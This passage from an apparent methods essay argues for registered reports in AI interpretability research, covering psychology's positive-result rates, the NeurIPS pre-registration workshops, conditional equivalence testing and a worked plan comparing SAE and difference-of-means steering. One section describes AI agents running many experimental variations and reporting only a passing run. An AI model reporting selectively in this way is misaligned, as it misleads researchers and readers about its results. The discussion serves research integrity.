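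A self-registered plan also gets no outside review. A reviewer might have asked Mahale to compare circuits of the same size, or Richards to control for distortion, while they could still change their designs. Registered reports provide that review and a commitment to publish whatever the result.

An ordinary registration includes no such commitment, even on an independent site. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed up 169 studies registered at least four years earlier on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The researchers had publicly shared only 104 of them. The registry makes private registrations public after four years, so other researchers can at least learn that a study was planned. A private code repository has no such deadline, and if its owner abandons a study after a null result, others may never learn of it.

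## Registered reports in AI research: the NeurIPS trial and the venues of 2026

The best evidence that registered reports get null results published comes from psychology. AI researchers have tried the format only briefly, at two workshops, the second of which produced three finished papers. Whether it would suit interpretability depends on how well it accommodates exploratory work, fast publication and experiments that are easy enough to run before anyone registers them.

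### Positive results in psychology

The comparison mentioned earlier comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which found positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology articles but only 44% of registered reports. The ordinary articles were a random sample, and the registered reports were all those published in psychology by November 2018.

The gap of 52 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 40 to 64, so chance does not explain it. But nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to check someone else's finding, and such studies would produce more null results in any format.

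A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and false ones reach significance 5% of the time, then

share positive = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

With 90% power, 44% of registered reports would have positive results if about 46% of their hypotheses were true, which is believable. Ordinary articles could reach 96% without bias only if their power and their share of true hypotheses were both at least about 96%. Yet Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field is notorious for low power. With 50% power, even researchers who tested only true hypotheses would get positive results just half the time.

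The choice of hypotheses may therefore explain much of the low rate in registered reports, but not the high rate in ordinary articles. Selective publication and flexible analysis are likelier causes of the high rate, and Scheel and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the two. In 2023, O'Mahony wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary articles. Matching helps with visible differences, such as topic, but it cannot remove differences in how much the researchers believed their hypotheses.

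### The NeurIPS pre-registration workshops

NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in December 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020), by the organisers of the first workshop, argued that the field rewards papers for beating the best previous score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. The organisers called their format pre-registration, but it was closer to a registered report because reviewers judged each proposal before the experiments took place.

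The 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, explains the process. Researchers submitted a proposal of up to five pages, with a hypothesis and an experimental protocol but no results. Reviewers had about a week to judge whether the planned experiments could settle the hypothesis, and authors then had a week to respond. Decisions came 33 days after the submission deadline. Researchers whose proposals were accepted had another six and a half months to run the experiments and submit a full paper to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). Reviewers then checked that they had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their plan.

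The call for papers asked authors to design their protocols with conclusive results in mind, but it did not mention power analysis or equivalence margins. A null result could therefore be published in the proceedings and still be uninformative.

The first round produced 23 completed papers, on subjects from video generation to hand tracking, published in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). At least one project seems to have dropped out, since one of the eight contributed talks has no paper in the volume. The organisers accepted ten proposals for the second round, but the dblp bibliography's page for it, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three completed papers.

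The seven missing papers matter because publication bias can return if authors decide whether to finish a study after seeing early results. Suppose five of the ten studies would have produced positive results and five null results, and authors finished half of the positive ones but only a tenth of the null ones. The expected number of papers would be three, the number that appeared, and on average five in six published results would be positive. The bias could also run the other way, because the proposals did not count as formal publications and an author with a striking result could take it to a more prestigious venue. The proposals are still on the workshop's website, so readers can at least see which studies did not appear in the proceedings.

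Anyone could test the format by counting the positive results in the 26 completed papers, as Scheel and colleagues did for psychology. If 44% were positive, the 95% interval would run from roughly 25% to 63%. That would distinguish the workshops from a literature with 96% positive results, although the missing papers could still change that conclusion.

*The pre-registration workshop*, which Albanie, Henriques and colleagues wrote before the 2021 workshop, mentions several requests to repeat the first one. However, dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no proceedings after 2021. The fall from 23 papers to three and the work of reviewing every study twice may each have discouraged the organisers from continuing.

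### Research that starts without a hypothesis

Two papers on natural language processing (NLP) set out much of the dispute over registration in AI. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for both pre-registration and registered reports, and lists questions that researchers should answer before they start. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a reply written as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic.

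The sceptic objects that many projects begin with a wish to understand a model rather than a hypothesis. In one well-known study, researchers found that a multilingual model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, especially between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have predicted every pattern that mattered. Much interpretability research is also exploratory, as when someone browses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see what a model represents.

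Supporters of registration mostly accept this. Gundersen (2021) concludes in *The Case Against Registered Reports* that there is no case against the format, but would limit it to experiments that test a hypothesis. Researchers find hypotheses worth registering through exploratory work. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following up an exploratory finding with a registered test on new data.

The boundary between confirmatory and exploratory work is not always clear. A researcher may notice a pattern, find an old paper that predicted it, and present the result as a test of that prediction. Søgaard and colleagues propose letting researchers relabel a registered study as exploratory if it changes direction. This relabeling would be important for null results, because a researcher who picks the outcome and the equivalence margin after seeing the data can nearly always find some version of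 the question with a null answer.

Tuning is another problem, because machine learning researchers try many settings and cannot predict which will work best. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest registering the range of settings or the search procedure rather than exact settings. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, divide registration into two steps. Before training, researchers record the question, data, metrics and baselines. After training and tuning, but before using the test data, they record the final model and any changes to the original plan.

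This arrangement would suit many probing studies. Kantamneni and colleagues could have registered their 113 datasets and their selection rule at the start. But some of their early results favoured SAEs until they found better baselines, so a study whose plan fixed the first baselines might have wrongly favoured SAEs. The two-step version leaves time to find better baselines before anyone sees the test results, and reviewers of a registered report might also have suggested some.

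Researchers may not follow a plan even after writing it down. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to their variables before training. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy were lower than expected, three students said they would respect the plan, and three described going back to the test data, which would make the reported accuracy too optimistic. With only six participants, the true share of students who would do this could be from about 12% to 88%. Still, the answers suggest that someone other than the researcher should check the finished study against the plan, as reviewers of registered reports do.

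### A field that moves faster than review

Gundersen concedes that an extra round of review slows research, which matters most for new ideas that someone else might publish first. The sceptic in the NLP dialogue adds that experiments on language models give much faster feedback than clinical trials. Reviewers are also researchers, so reviewing a plan may save computing time but not researchers' time. The supporter replies that commenting on a plan takes far less time than writing a paper, and that reviewers who have read the plan can assess the finished study more quickly. Advice before the experiments also becomes more valuable as models become more expensive to train.

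Reviews at the NeurIPS workshop took 33 days from deadline to decision. Training the 30 SAEs for a conclusive version of one comparison by Korznikov and colleagues would take about 15 days on a single GPU, so waiting for a decision first would more than triple the time to a result. For probes on stored activations, which can take minutes to train, waiting would take up nearly all the time. The delay is easier to justify for a study that needs dozens of training runs, where a reviewer who spots a weak control could save weeks of computing.

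Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that registered reports relieve the pressure to publish quickly, because once a journal has accepted a plan, its authors needn't worry that another group will publish first. The sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' paper doubts this. If an accepted plan gives its authors a claim to the idea, researchers will rush to register ideas they may never test. If it doesn't, a group with more computers can read the plan and finish first. Keeping plans private until publication would prevent this, but other groups might then unknowingly do the same study.

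Such duplication can be useful, as it was when several teams tested SAE probes around the same time. If two groups independently run the same comparison with equal precision, combining their results reduces the standard error by about 30%. A journal that accepted both studies would get better evidence than one that reserved the question for the first group to register.

Conference deadlines are a more practical obstacle. Most AI conferences review papers once a year, while a registered report needs two reviews with an experiment in between. Gundersen considers using conferences with several review cycles, but points out that some authors would miss the last deadline and leave an accepted plan without results.

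In software engineering, the International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution (ICSME) has a registered reports track, which runs again in 2026. The conference reviews study plans, and researchers present the accepted plans there. They then submit the completed study to a journal, *Empirical Software Engineering*, so they do not have to finish it by a conference deadline. An AI conference could do the same with a journal that accepts submissions all year, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

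### Registering a result that is already known

In machine learning, where models and datasets are often public, researchers can easily run a study before registering it, and this is hard to detect. To illustrate, Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates planning to study ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine one, form a hypothesis, register it, and test it on the other nine. Or he could examine all ten, register what he found as his hypothesis, and then pretend to test it.

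The two options cause different problems. In the first, the pilot and the main study use separate data, so the registered test is valid, but the pilot determines which hypotheses researchers register. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, the pilot has 50% power, and researchers register only the hypotheses it supports. About 91% of the registered hypotheses will be true. With 90% power in the main study, 82% of the registered reports will have positive results, compared with 48% without a pilot. Nearly three quarters of the original hypotheses never reach a journal, so readers do not learn that anyone tested them.

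The second option makes the registered test worthless. A researcher who has already seen the result can choose a hypothesis that fits it, or an equivalence margin just wide enough for the data to pass.

The supporter in the dialogue suggests registering studies before collecting the data. The sceptic answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and that few NLP papers introduce new data. But a study can make new observations on old tasks. If the unit of analysis is the training run, researchers can register the comparison before training the models. If the unit is the model, they can include models that haven't been released yet. Neither step stops someone determined to cheat, who can train the models in secret. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that no form of registration prevents fraud, but think that more openness makes it harder.

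In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), Mark Rubin argues that readers do not need to know the original plan if researchers justify their methods, share their data and code, and show that their conclusions survive other reasonable analyses. In one of his examples, researchers test whether jelly beans of 20 colours are linked to acne and report only the link with green ones. Anyone who looks at the public data can see that the researchers also tested the other 19 colours.

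This suits interpretability better than most fields, because anyone with the code and an open model can often rerun the experiment under different settings. It could also expose problems that registration would miss. Hofman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Registering either measure alone would be honest, but readers would not learn the other result.

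However, Rubin's argument is about whether readers can trust a published finding, not whether a null result will be published. Rubin expects reviewers to notice when an article omits a hypothesis relevant to its conclusions. Reviewers of a paper about a successful probe might think of other explanations for its success, but they could not work out how many similar probes had failed. A commitment to publish helps null results get published, and shared code then helps readers check them.

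### Safe hypotheses and hard-to-prove nulls

The sceptic also fears that researchers will register only predictions that are almost certain to succeed. Researchers who commit to a hypothesis in public may feel obliged to defend it, and so could be more inclined to read ambiguous results in its favour. Supervisors might steer students towards small, predictable projects if registration improved the chances of publication.

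The figures from psychology count against the first worry, that researchers will register safe predictions. Only 44% of registered predictions succeeded, and safe ones should have succeeded more often. This evidence is limited, because early users of registered reports may have been unusually keen to test doubtful claims, and pilots cost more in psychology than in AI. A registered report also removes the main reason for registering safe predictions, since a null result does not prevent publication.

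A deeper objection is that negative claims are harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique can help by finding one setting in which it does, but showing that it never helps would require trying every implementation, model and dataset. The sceptic suggests that this difficulty, rather than bias, may be why NLP has so few papers with negative results. The supporter answers that positive papers often overgeneralise too.

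The asymmetry comes from the scope of the claims, not from the statistics. At 80% power, an ordinary two-sided test needs about 7.85 × (σ/δ)² paired observations to detect a true difference of δ. Showing that a difference is smaller than δ, when it is really zero, takes 8.56 × (σ/δ)², only 9% more. A null claim becomes manageable when the researcher limits it to a named method, a set of tasks and a margin. Readers may not care about such a narrow claim, but reviewers of a plan can ask for settings that matter to readers before the researcher spends any money.

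As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for research that tests hypotheses in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they argue, being wrong does fairly little harm because open publication lets others correct mistakes quickly. In interpretability, the rule might cover claims that a monitor reliably detects deception or that a model lacks a certain kind of hidden ability. Their case for exempting most other work depends on corrections being easy to find, but Lan and colleagues say that corrections in interpretability are often hard to find.

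### Publishing only conclusive results

Campbell and Gustafson (2017) propose an alternative to registered reports in *Conditional Equivalence Testing*. They worry that a journal that promises to publish every sound study will fill up with ambiguous results. Many journals that offer registered reports guard against this by requiring 80% or 90% power. But this requirement shuts out researchers with expensive methods or small budgets, and power calculations are often too optimistic because they rely on published effects that publication bias has inflated.

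Under their policy, researchers still register a plan before collecting data, and reviewers assess it. The researchers set an equivalence margin for each hypothesis instead of demonstrating a certain level of power, and the reviewers check that each margin is narrow enough. The journal then accepts the study on condition that the result is conclusive. The researchers first run an ordinary test of whether the effect is zero. If that is significant, the result is positive. If not, they run an equivalence test, which determines whether the result is negative or inconclusive.

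| | Registered report | Conditional equivalence testing |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the results | Yes | Yes |
| Main statistical requirement | Usually 80% or 90% power | A margin for each hypothesis |
| Journal accepts positive results | Yes | Yes |
| Journal accepts negative results | Yes | Yes |
| Journal accepts inconclusive results | Yes | Rarely |

This scheme counts an effect as positive if it differs significantly from zero, even when it is smaller than the margin. Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge that such a result may look much more like a negative one, and they recommend also reporting confidence intervals.

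Their policy would reduce but not eliminate the exaggeration that publication bias causes. In the earlier example with 16 datasets per team, 17% of teams published, and they reported an average gain of 0.025 when the true gain was 0.01. If journals adopted conditional equivalence testing with a margin of 0.02, another 17% of teams could publish a finding of equivalence, and the average published gain would fall to about 0.012. Half the papers would report a gain and the other half would report that any gain was negligible, and both conclusions would be correct because the true gain is above zero but below the margin. The remaining two thirds of teams would have inconclusive results and publish nothing.

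The policy also changes the incentives for choosing a sample size. Campbell and Gustafson consider a researcher who registers 20 studies with eight observations each, all testing effects that do not exist. The chance that at least one gives a false positive is 64%. A single study with all 160 observations would have a 98% chance of a conclusive result, so a researcher who only wants a publication should prefer the large study. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* likewise finds that conditional equivalence testing gives scientists another reason to seek enough power.

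But the 98% figure is based on a margin of half a standard deviation and a lenient 10% threshold for the equivalence test. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, 160 observations in two groups would almost never be enough to show equivalence. The large study's chance of publication would fall below 10%, and running 20 tiny studies would again be the better way to get published. Reviewers who insist on a narrow margin could bring back the incentive that the policy was meant to remove, unless they also check the sample size.

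Campbell and Gustafson suggest making each researcher's history of registered studies public to discourage this tactic. In a later version of the paper, *Conditional equivalence testing*, they add that journals could combine their policy with a power requirement in fields where small studies are a particular problem. Such a requirement would make sense in interpretability research, where many comparisons rely on three training seeds or fewer. It would also make the policy nearly the same as a registered report.

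The remaining difference is what happens to inconclusive studies. Rejecting them keeps a journal readable, but several can be informative together. Combining four equally precise comparisons, each too noisy to exclude a gain of 0.02, halves the standard error. If journals reject such studies, researchers need somewhere else to publish them.

### Where an interpretability null can go in 2026

In 2021 Gundersen checked the websites of the 20 highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered them at the time. *Royal Society Open Science*, a general science journal, did publish registered reports, but Gundersen could not find one about AI there. The lack of AI journals offering the format was therefore not the only obstacle.

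Other outlets have welcomed null results without reviewing the study plan first. In 2020 the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better invited papers on unexpected results and told reviewers to reward understanding, openness and reproducibility instead of high performance. Authors submitted finished studies, so the workshop could not help them improve a weak design. It also received only results that authors had found interesting enough to write up.

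The *Alignment Journal*, a new journal for AI alignment research, also welcomes negative results, but its editors reject interpretability findings without review if the authors make no formal claim about what the findings establish. This rule could usefully push authors to state null results precisely. "We ablated the feature and saw no change" would probably be rejected, but a claim that the ablation changes accuracy by less than one percentage point, for a stated model and set of prompts, has a better chance. The rule is harder on exploratory studies that find nothing, because they often have no such claim to make. The journal does not guarantee publication before the results are known, and one of its founders has called results-blind review a low priority.

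Researchers who fail to reproduce a published finding can also present that result at NeurIPS, where the machine learning reproducibility challenge became an official track in 2026. The track takes papers that TMLR has already accepted, so a failed replication can appear both in a journal and at a major conference, which may give it some of the prestige that replications usually lack. The track suits null results about well-known claims, but it does little for a student whose own new method fails, because there is no earlier paper to replicate. Reviewers also see the results before deciding, so they may still demand more from a failed replication than from a successful one.

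Lan and colleagues propose going further, with continuous review of interpretability research on a shared platform where replications and critiques would stay attached to the original work. This would help readers find null results too small to justify a paper. The platform would not show how many studies researchers had started and abandoned; that would require a registry.

Aaron Scher considered a registry for AI safety experiments and concluded that it would not be worthwhile. This seems right for quick exploratory experiments, since describing one could take longer than running it, and a list of thousands of half-formed ideas would be of little use to anyone. Registration makes more sense for a small number of expensive or influential tests, such as those a company might cite as evidence that a model is safe. The few hours spent registering such a test would be a tiny part of its budget,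 and knowing about the abandoned tests could change how readers interpret the published ones.

### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents make it easier to run experiments that nobody reports. A person who spends a month on a failed comparison has some reason to write it up, but an agent can try dozens of variations in a day and report only the best. If each variation has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, 20 variations have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

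The same arithmetic applies to null results. Suppose a researcher wants to show that an edit does not harm a model, but it does slightly more harm than the margin allows. A single equivalence test will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. If an agent repeats the study 20 times with fresh samples and reports only a run that passes, the chance of falsely declaring equivalence can also reach 64%. Any researcher who benefits from a null result has a reason to report selectively, though readers tend to look for selective reporting in positive findings.

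Such problems would be hard to spot from a write-up, especially as missing statistical significance was the most common consistency failure in the mostly agent-run projects that Bai and colleagues checked. Without an interval or the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether a null result is precise or whether it was the only null result among the attempts.

Agents can also make honest reporting easier. Software can log every run automatically, including the failures, so readers would know how many attempts were made without extra work for the researcher. An agent could follow an accepted plan exactly and produce the planned analysis whatever the result. It might also complete studies that researchers abandon, like some of the seven missing from the 2021 workshop's proceedings.

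Logs are only useful if they are complete, and a researcher can run pilots in one project, then start another and submit only its log. After accepting a plan, reviewers could choose models or random seeds and ask agents to repeat the main comparison on them. This would limit the value of secret pilots, because a result that depends on a lucky seed would probably not replicate. It would also make reviewers' time the main resource a registered report uses. If agents write plans as quickly as they run experiments, journals will have to decide which questions deserve that time.

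## A registered report for an interpretability question, step by step

The example in this section is a hypothetical study of whether steering a model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature changes a target behaviour more than steering it with a simple difference-of-means direction.

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it generates text. One option is the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that do not. The alternative is the direction that an SAE stores for a matching feature. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect more from SAEs, which is that a direction built from a few relevant features should carry less unrelated content, such as style or topic.

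### What published comparisons suggest

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts at each of four model layers. A language model gave each response separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

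| Model and layer | Difference of means | SAE | Gap | Concepts won by difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 63.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.027 | 55.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.191 | 0.131 | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.018 | 52.2% |

The small gaps at the later layers may be floor effects. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.17 on the same scale for Gemma-2-9B without steering, though with a different judge.

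Later papers report much better results for SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) kept only features that, when amplified, raise the probability of the expected words. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B these scored 0.546, compared with 0.322 for difference of means. But the 0.322 comes from AxBench and covers every concept, while the 0.546 covers only the features that passed the filter. When Arad and colleagues reran the SAE method without the filter, it scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Scores for difference of means also vary between papers. Xenos and colleagues measured 0.48 on the same model. These discrepancies are as large as the disputed differences between methods, so a baseline copied from another paper is of little use.

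Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features with labelled data and came close to a light form of fine-tuning, but they too took most baselines from AxBench. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts, which may have been easier. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports that SAE steering matches difference of means at following instructions. The best SAE feature succeeded on 44% of requests for JSON, compared with 98% for difference of means. For lowercase text, the figures were 92% and 96%, from a single run. The paper sets no equivalence margin, so readers cannot tell how close two results must be to "match".

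### The claim, the measure and the margin

The plan uses the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the layers where AxBench found the highest scores. The quantity of interest, μ, is the average score of SAE steering minus that of difference-of-means steering. It averages over concepts and SAE training seeds and weights the two models equally. The hypothesis is that μ is above 0.02.

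The outcome is the AxBench score divided by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. The judge is a fixed version of an open-weight model, because an update can change the scoring. Its prompt does not include which method produced a response. Judges make mistakes, and Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly expressed a concept but received a zero for it. If the judge misses a fifth of the successes of both methods, a true difference of 0.025 shrinks to 0.020, which makes equivalence too easy to show. People therefore rate 300 of the responses blind, to estimate how often the judge misses a success. In a similar check by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated 296 responses and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge.

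The margin is 0.02, equivalent to turning two of every 100 responses from complete failures into perfect ones. A team that already has labelled examples would be unlikely to train an SAE for a smaller gain. The margin is also about a third of the gap AxBench found at these two layers, which is 0.06 on the new scale. The journal *Psychology of Consciousness* requires similar reasons from authors who want to support a null, who must justify the effect size from the scientific context and not use a default value, according to PCI Registered Reports' *List of PCI RR-friendly journals*.

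### Concepts, seeds and sample size

The plan needs many concepts because steering works far better on some than on others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering towards a continent raised the probability of the right answer by 0.77 in one model, while steering towards odd or even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. The effect also varies across prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that between 3% and 50% of the examples in a dataset moved in the wrong direction. The plan uses ten test prompts per concept, drawn separately for each concept.

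*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that identically trained SAEs learn different features, so the researchers train six SAEs per model from different seeds and test every concept with every SAE. The study uses only two models, which are not a random sample, so it can support claims about those two but not about language models in general.

If σ_c is the standard deviation of the difference across concepts, σ_s is its standard deviation across seeds, C is the number of concepts and K is the number of SAEs, then approximately

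SE = √(σ_c²/C + σ_s²/K)

AxBench does not report σ_c, but it can be estimated from the win rates. If differences are roughly normal, winning 63.2% of concepts with a mean lead of 0.060 implies that σ_c is 0.060/0.337, or about 0.18. The other chosen layer gives the same value. The estimate is rough because the paper's text gives a slightly higher average win rate than its table. AxBench used five test prompts per concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.43 on the original scale. With that much variation, using ten prompts per concept would reduce σ_c to about 0.15.

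Nobody seems to have published σ_s for steering. In the studies of other SAE metrics described earlier, σ_s ranged from 0.002 to 0.049. The plan assumes 0.01.

With 800 concepts and 12 SAEs, the standard error is

√(0.15²/800 + 0.01²/12) ≈ 0.0060

and the 90% interval extends about 0.010 on either side of the estimate. If the true difference is zero, the study has 90% power to show equivalence. If difference of means is ahead by 0.037, its average lead across all four AxBench layers, the study has 88% power to show that the lead exceeds the margin.

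If the assumption about seeds is wrong and σ_s is really 0.02, the power to show equivalence falls to about 61%. Doubling the number of concepts would raise it to 76%, and doubling the number of SAEs to 82%.

### Equal effort for both methods

When comparing two methods, researchers often tune one more than the other. *IDEEA* (2026) tuned difference of means over every layer and four strengths, but tried only three strengths of one ready-made SAE feature. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) deliberately gave its SAE method a wider range of strengths. Either choice may be sensible, but it makes a small difference between methods hard to interpret.

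Each method gets the same 144 labelled examples per concept, three candidate directions, eight strengths and five tuning prompts. The researchers scale all directions to the same length, so a given strength is equivalent for both methods. For each method and concept, they use the tuning prompts to choose the best of the 24 combinations of direction and strength, then score it on the test prompts.

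For the SAE, they shortlist 50 features that separate the labelled examples well, then take the three with the strongest effect on the expected words. They include the second step because AxBench found that choosing features only for how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. Of the three versions of difference of means, one averages over all tokens, one averages over the response only, and one measures from the mean of all concepts instead of from neutral text.

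The concepts come from a random draw of Stack Exchange topic tags, as in Jørgensen and Hansen, rather than from a list of SAE features. A concept is eligible if the model can express it when prompted to. Eligible concepts stay in the sample even if an SAE has no good feature for them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), filtering out less promising features raised SAE steering scores by about 23%, averaged over different cut-offs, but that improvement doesn't help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts.

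### Checks that come before the result

Two methods that both fail would pass an equivalence test. The plan therefore requires difference of means to beat a random direction by at least 0.05 in each model. An unsteered model would be a weaker comparison, because any disturbance can change the output. In *SAE++* (2026), random steering suppressed a concept 9.6% of the time, but the concept never disappeared without steering.

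The study also needs a positive control with an effect not much larger than the margin. Xenos and colleagues found that the score of a difference-of-means method fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when they took about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. A milder imbalance should lower the score less, so it can serve as the control. The researchers adjust the imbalance in a pilot until the loss is about 0.04 on the new scale, then compare directions from balanced and unbalanced training examples on all 800 concepts. The control passes if the 90% interval for the loss lies entirely above 0.02.

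Software keeps the SAE scores locked until both checks pass. If either fails, the article reports the failure and draws no conclusion about SAEs. Journals already ask authors to describe such checks in advance, and PsychOpen's *What is a Registered Report?* lists positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects among them.

### Analysis, alternatives and deviations

The main analysis averages the differences and computes one 90% interval. It estimates σ_c from the 800 concept averages and σ_s from the SAE averages within each model. The article also gives an interval for each model, since opposite effects in different models could cancel in the overall average. If the assumptions hold, each model's interval has about 81% power to show equivalence.

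Four alternative specifications test whether the conclusion depends on a debatable choice:

- A second judge rates the test responses.
- The outcome is the concept rating alone, among fluent responses.
- The SAE direction combines several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice.
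- Public SAEs replace the newly trained ones.

The main analysis decides the verdict, and the researchers name any alternative that leads to a different one.

The plan also covers foreseeable problems. If an SAE fails a preset reconstruction check, the researchers replace it with one trained using the next seed on a list. If the judge returns an unreadable rating, it gets one more try. If that also fails, the response scores zero, and the researchers count these cases for each method. If an unforeseen problem arises, they write to the editor before unlocking the scores. Any changes they think of after unlocking go into a separate exploratory section.

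Editors have some discretion over deviations from the registered plan. Cambridge University Press' *how to peer review registered reports* asks reviewers to check that authors have explained and justified each one. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* warns that the journal may withdraw its acceptance if a deviation is too great.

### What the pilot may decide

The pilot uses 50 concepts and four SAEs that do not appear in the main study. Researchers may use it to fix bugs, set the range of strengths, adjust the imbalance in the positive control and estimate computing time. They may also use it to update σ_c and σ_s, and therefore the sample size.

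The researchers may not use the pilot to change the margin, the outcome or the direction of the hypothesis, or to find layers or kinds of concept where their favourite method performs best. They publish the pilot results with the article but do not add them to the main data.

Four SAEs give only a crude estimate of σ_s, and the true value could be almost four times as large, so the plan includes a second check. After scoring the first 12 SAEs, the software reports only the standard deviation of their averages, without showing which method is ahead. If it is above 0.015, the researchers train 12 more. Because this decision depends only on the spread, they have little room to influence the verdict.

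### Four possible conclusions

The conclusion depends on where the 90% interval lies. To call SAE steering superior, the researchers must reject every difference up to 0.02, not just zero. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls this a minimum effect test. The four possible conclusions, with invented results, would read as follows.

| Verdict | Estimate and 90% interval | Conclusion in the article |
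|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0.034 (0.024 to 0.044) | In these two models, SAE steering scored higher on average, by more than the smallest difference that matters. |
| Inferior | −0.037 (−0.047 to −0.027) | SAE steering scored lower on average, by more than the smallest difference that matters. |
| Equivalent | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.014) | Any average difference between the methods is smaller than 0.02. Individual concepts may differ by more. |
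| Inconclusive | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) | SAE steering scored higher on average, but the data do not show whether its advantage is large enough to matter. |

An interval from −0.025 to −0.005 would also be inconclusive, but it would rule out any advantage for SAEs. The article should report that finding because it answers the original question. Under the Cambridge guidance, reviewers should disregard conclusiveness, importance and novelty, so an inconclusive result does not prevent publication.

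### Computing, calendar and newer models

Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours to train an SAE. If each SAE takes that long on the smaller model and 24 hours on the larger, training all 12 takes nine days on one GPU. Tuning and testing require about 1.5 million responses of 128 tokens. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports 34 milliseconds per token for the smaller model and 57 for the larger. At those speeds, generating the responses one at a time would take about 100 GPU-days. Generating 32 at once would take about six, assuming half the ideal speed-up. The judge's 4.4 million ratings might take another week.

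The total is roughly 22 GPU-days, or 45 with the controls, alternative specifications and some mistakes. Eight GPUs could finish in a week.

Review would take much longer than the experiments. A realistic schedule might run nine months, with two for the pilot and the plan, three for stage 1 review, one for the experiments, and three for writing and stage 2 review. The Society for Research in Child Development asks authors to include a timeline in their plan and lets them negotiate extensions.

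The team can use PCI Registered Reports, which reviews studies independently of journals, instead of finding an AI journal that offers registered reports. Thirty-five journals have agreed to accept its recommendations without further scientific review. They include *PeerJ Computer Science*, which sets no minimum power, and *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal that requires 90% power at a 2% significance level.

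By the time the article appears, few people may still use the two Gemma models, which date from 2024. Their weights will still be available, so others can repeat the study, which might be impossible with a model that a company serves online and later withdraws. The plan can also include the first open-weight model with 5 to 15 billion parameters released after stage 1 acceptance. The researchers train six SAEs on it, run the same analysis and report the result separately. Using a model that wasn't out when the plan was accepted also guards against secret pilots.

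### Pooling inconclusive studies

Many teams lack the resources for 12 SAEs and 800 concepts. With four SAEs and about 110 concepts, the standard error would be 0.015. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have a 90% interval of ±0.025, so the study could not show equivalence at a margin of 0.02.

Several such studies can do so together. The standard method weights each estimate dᵢ by its precision:

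pooled estimate = Σ(dᵢ/SEᵢ²) / Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

pooled SE = 1/√Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

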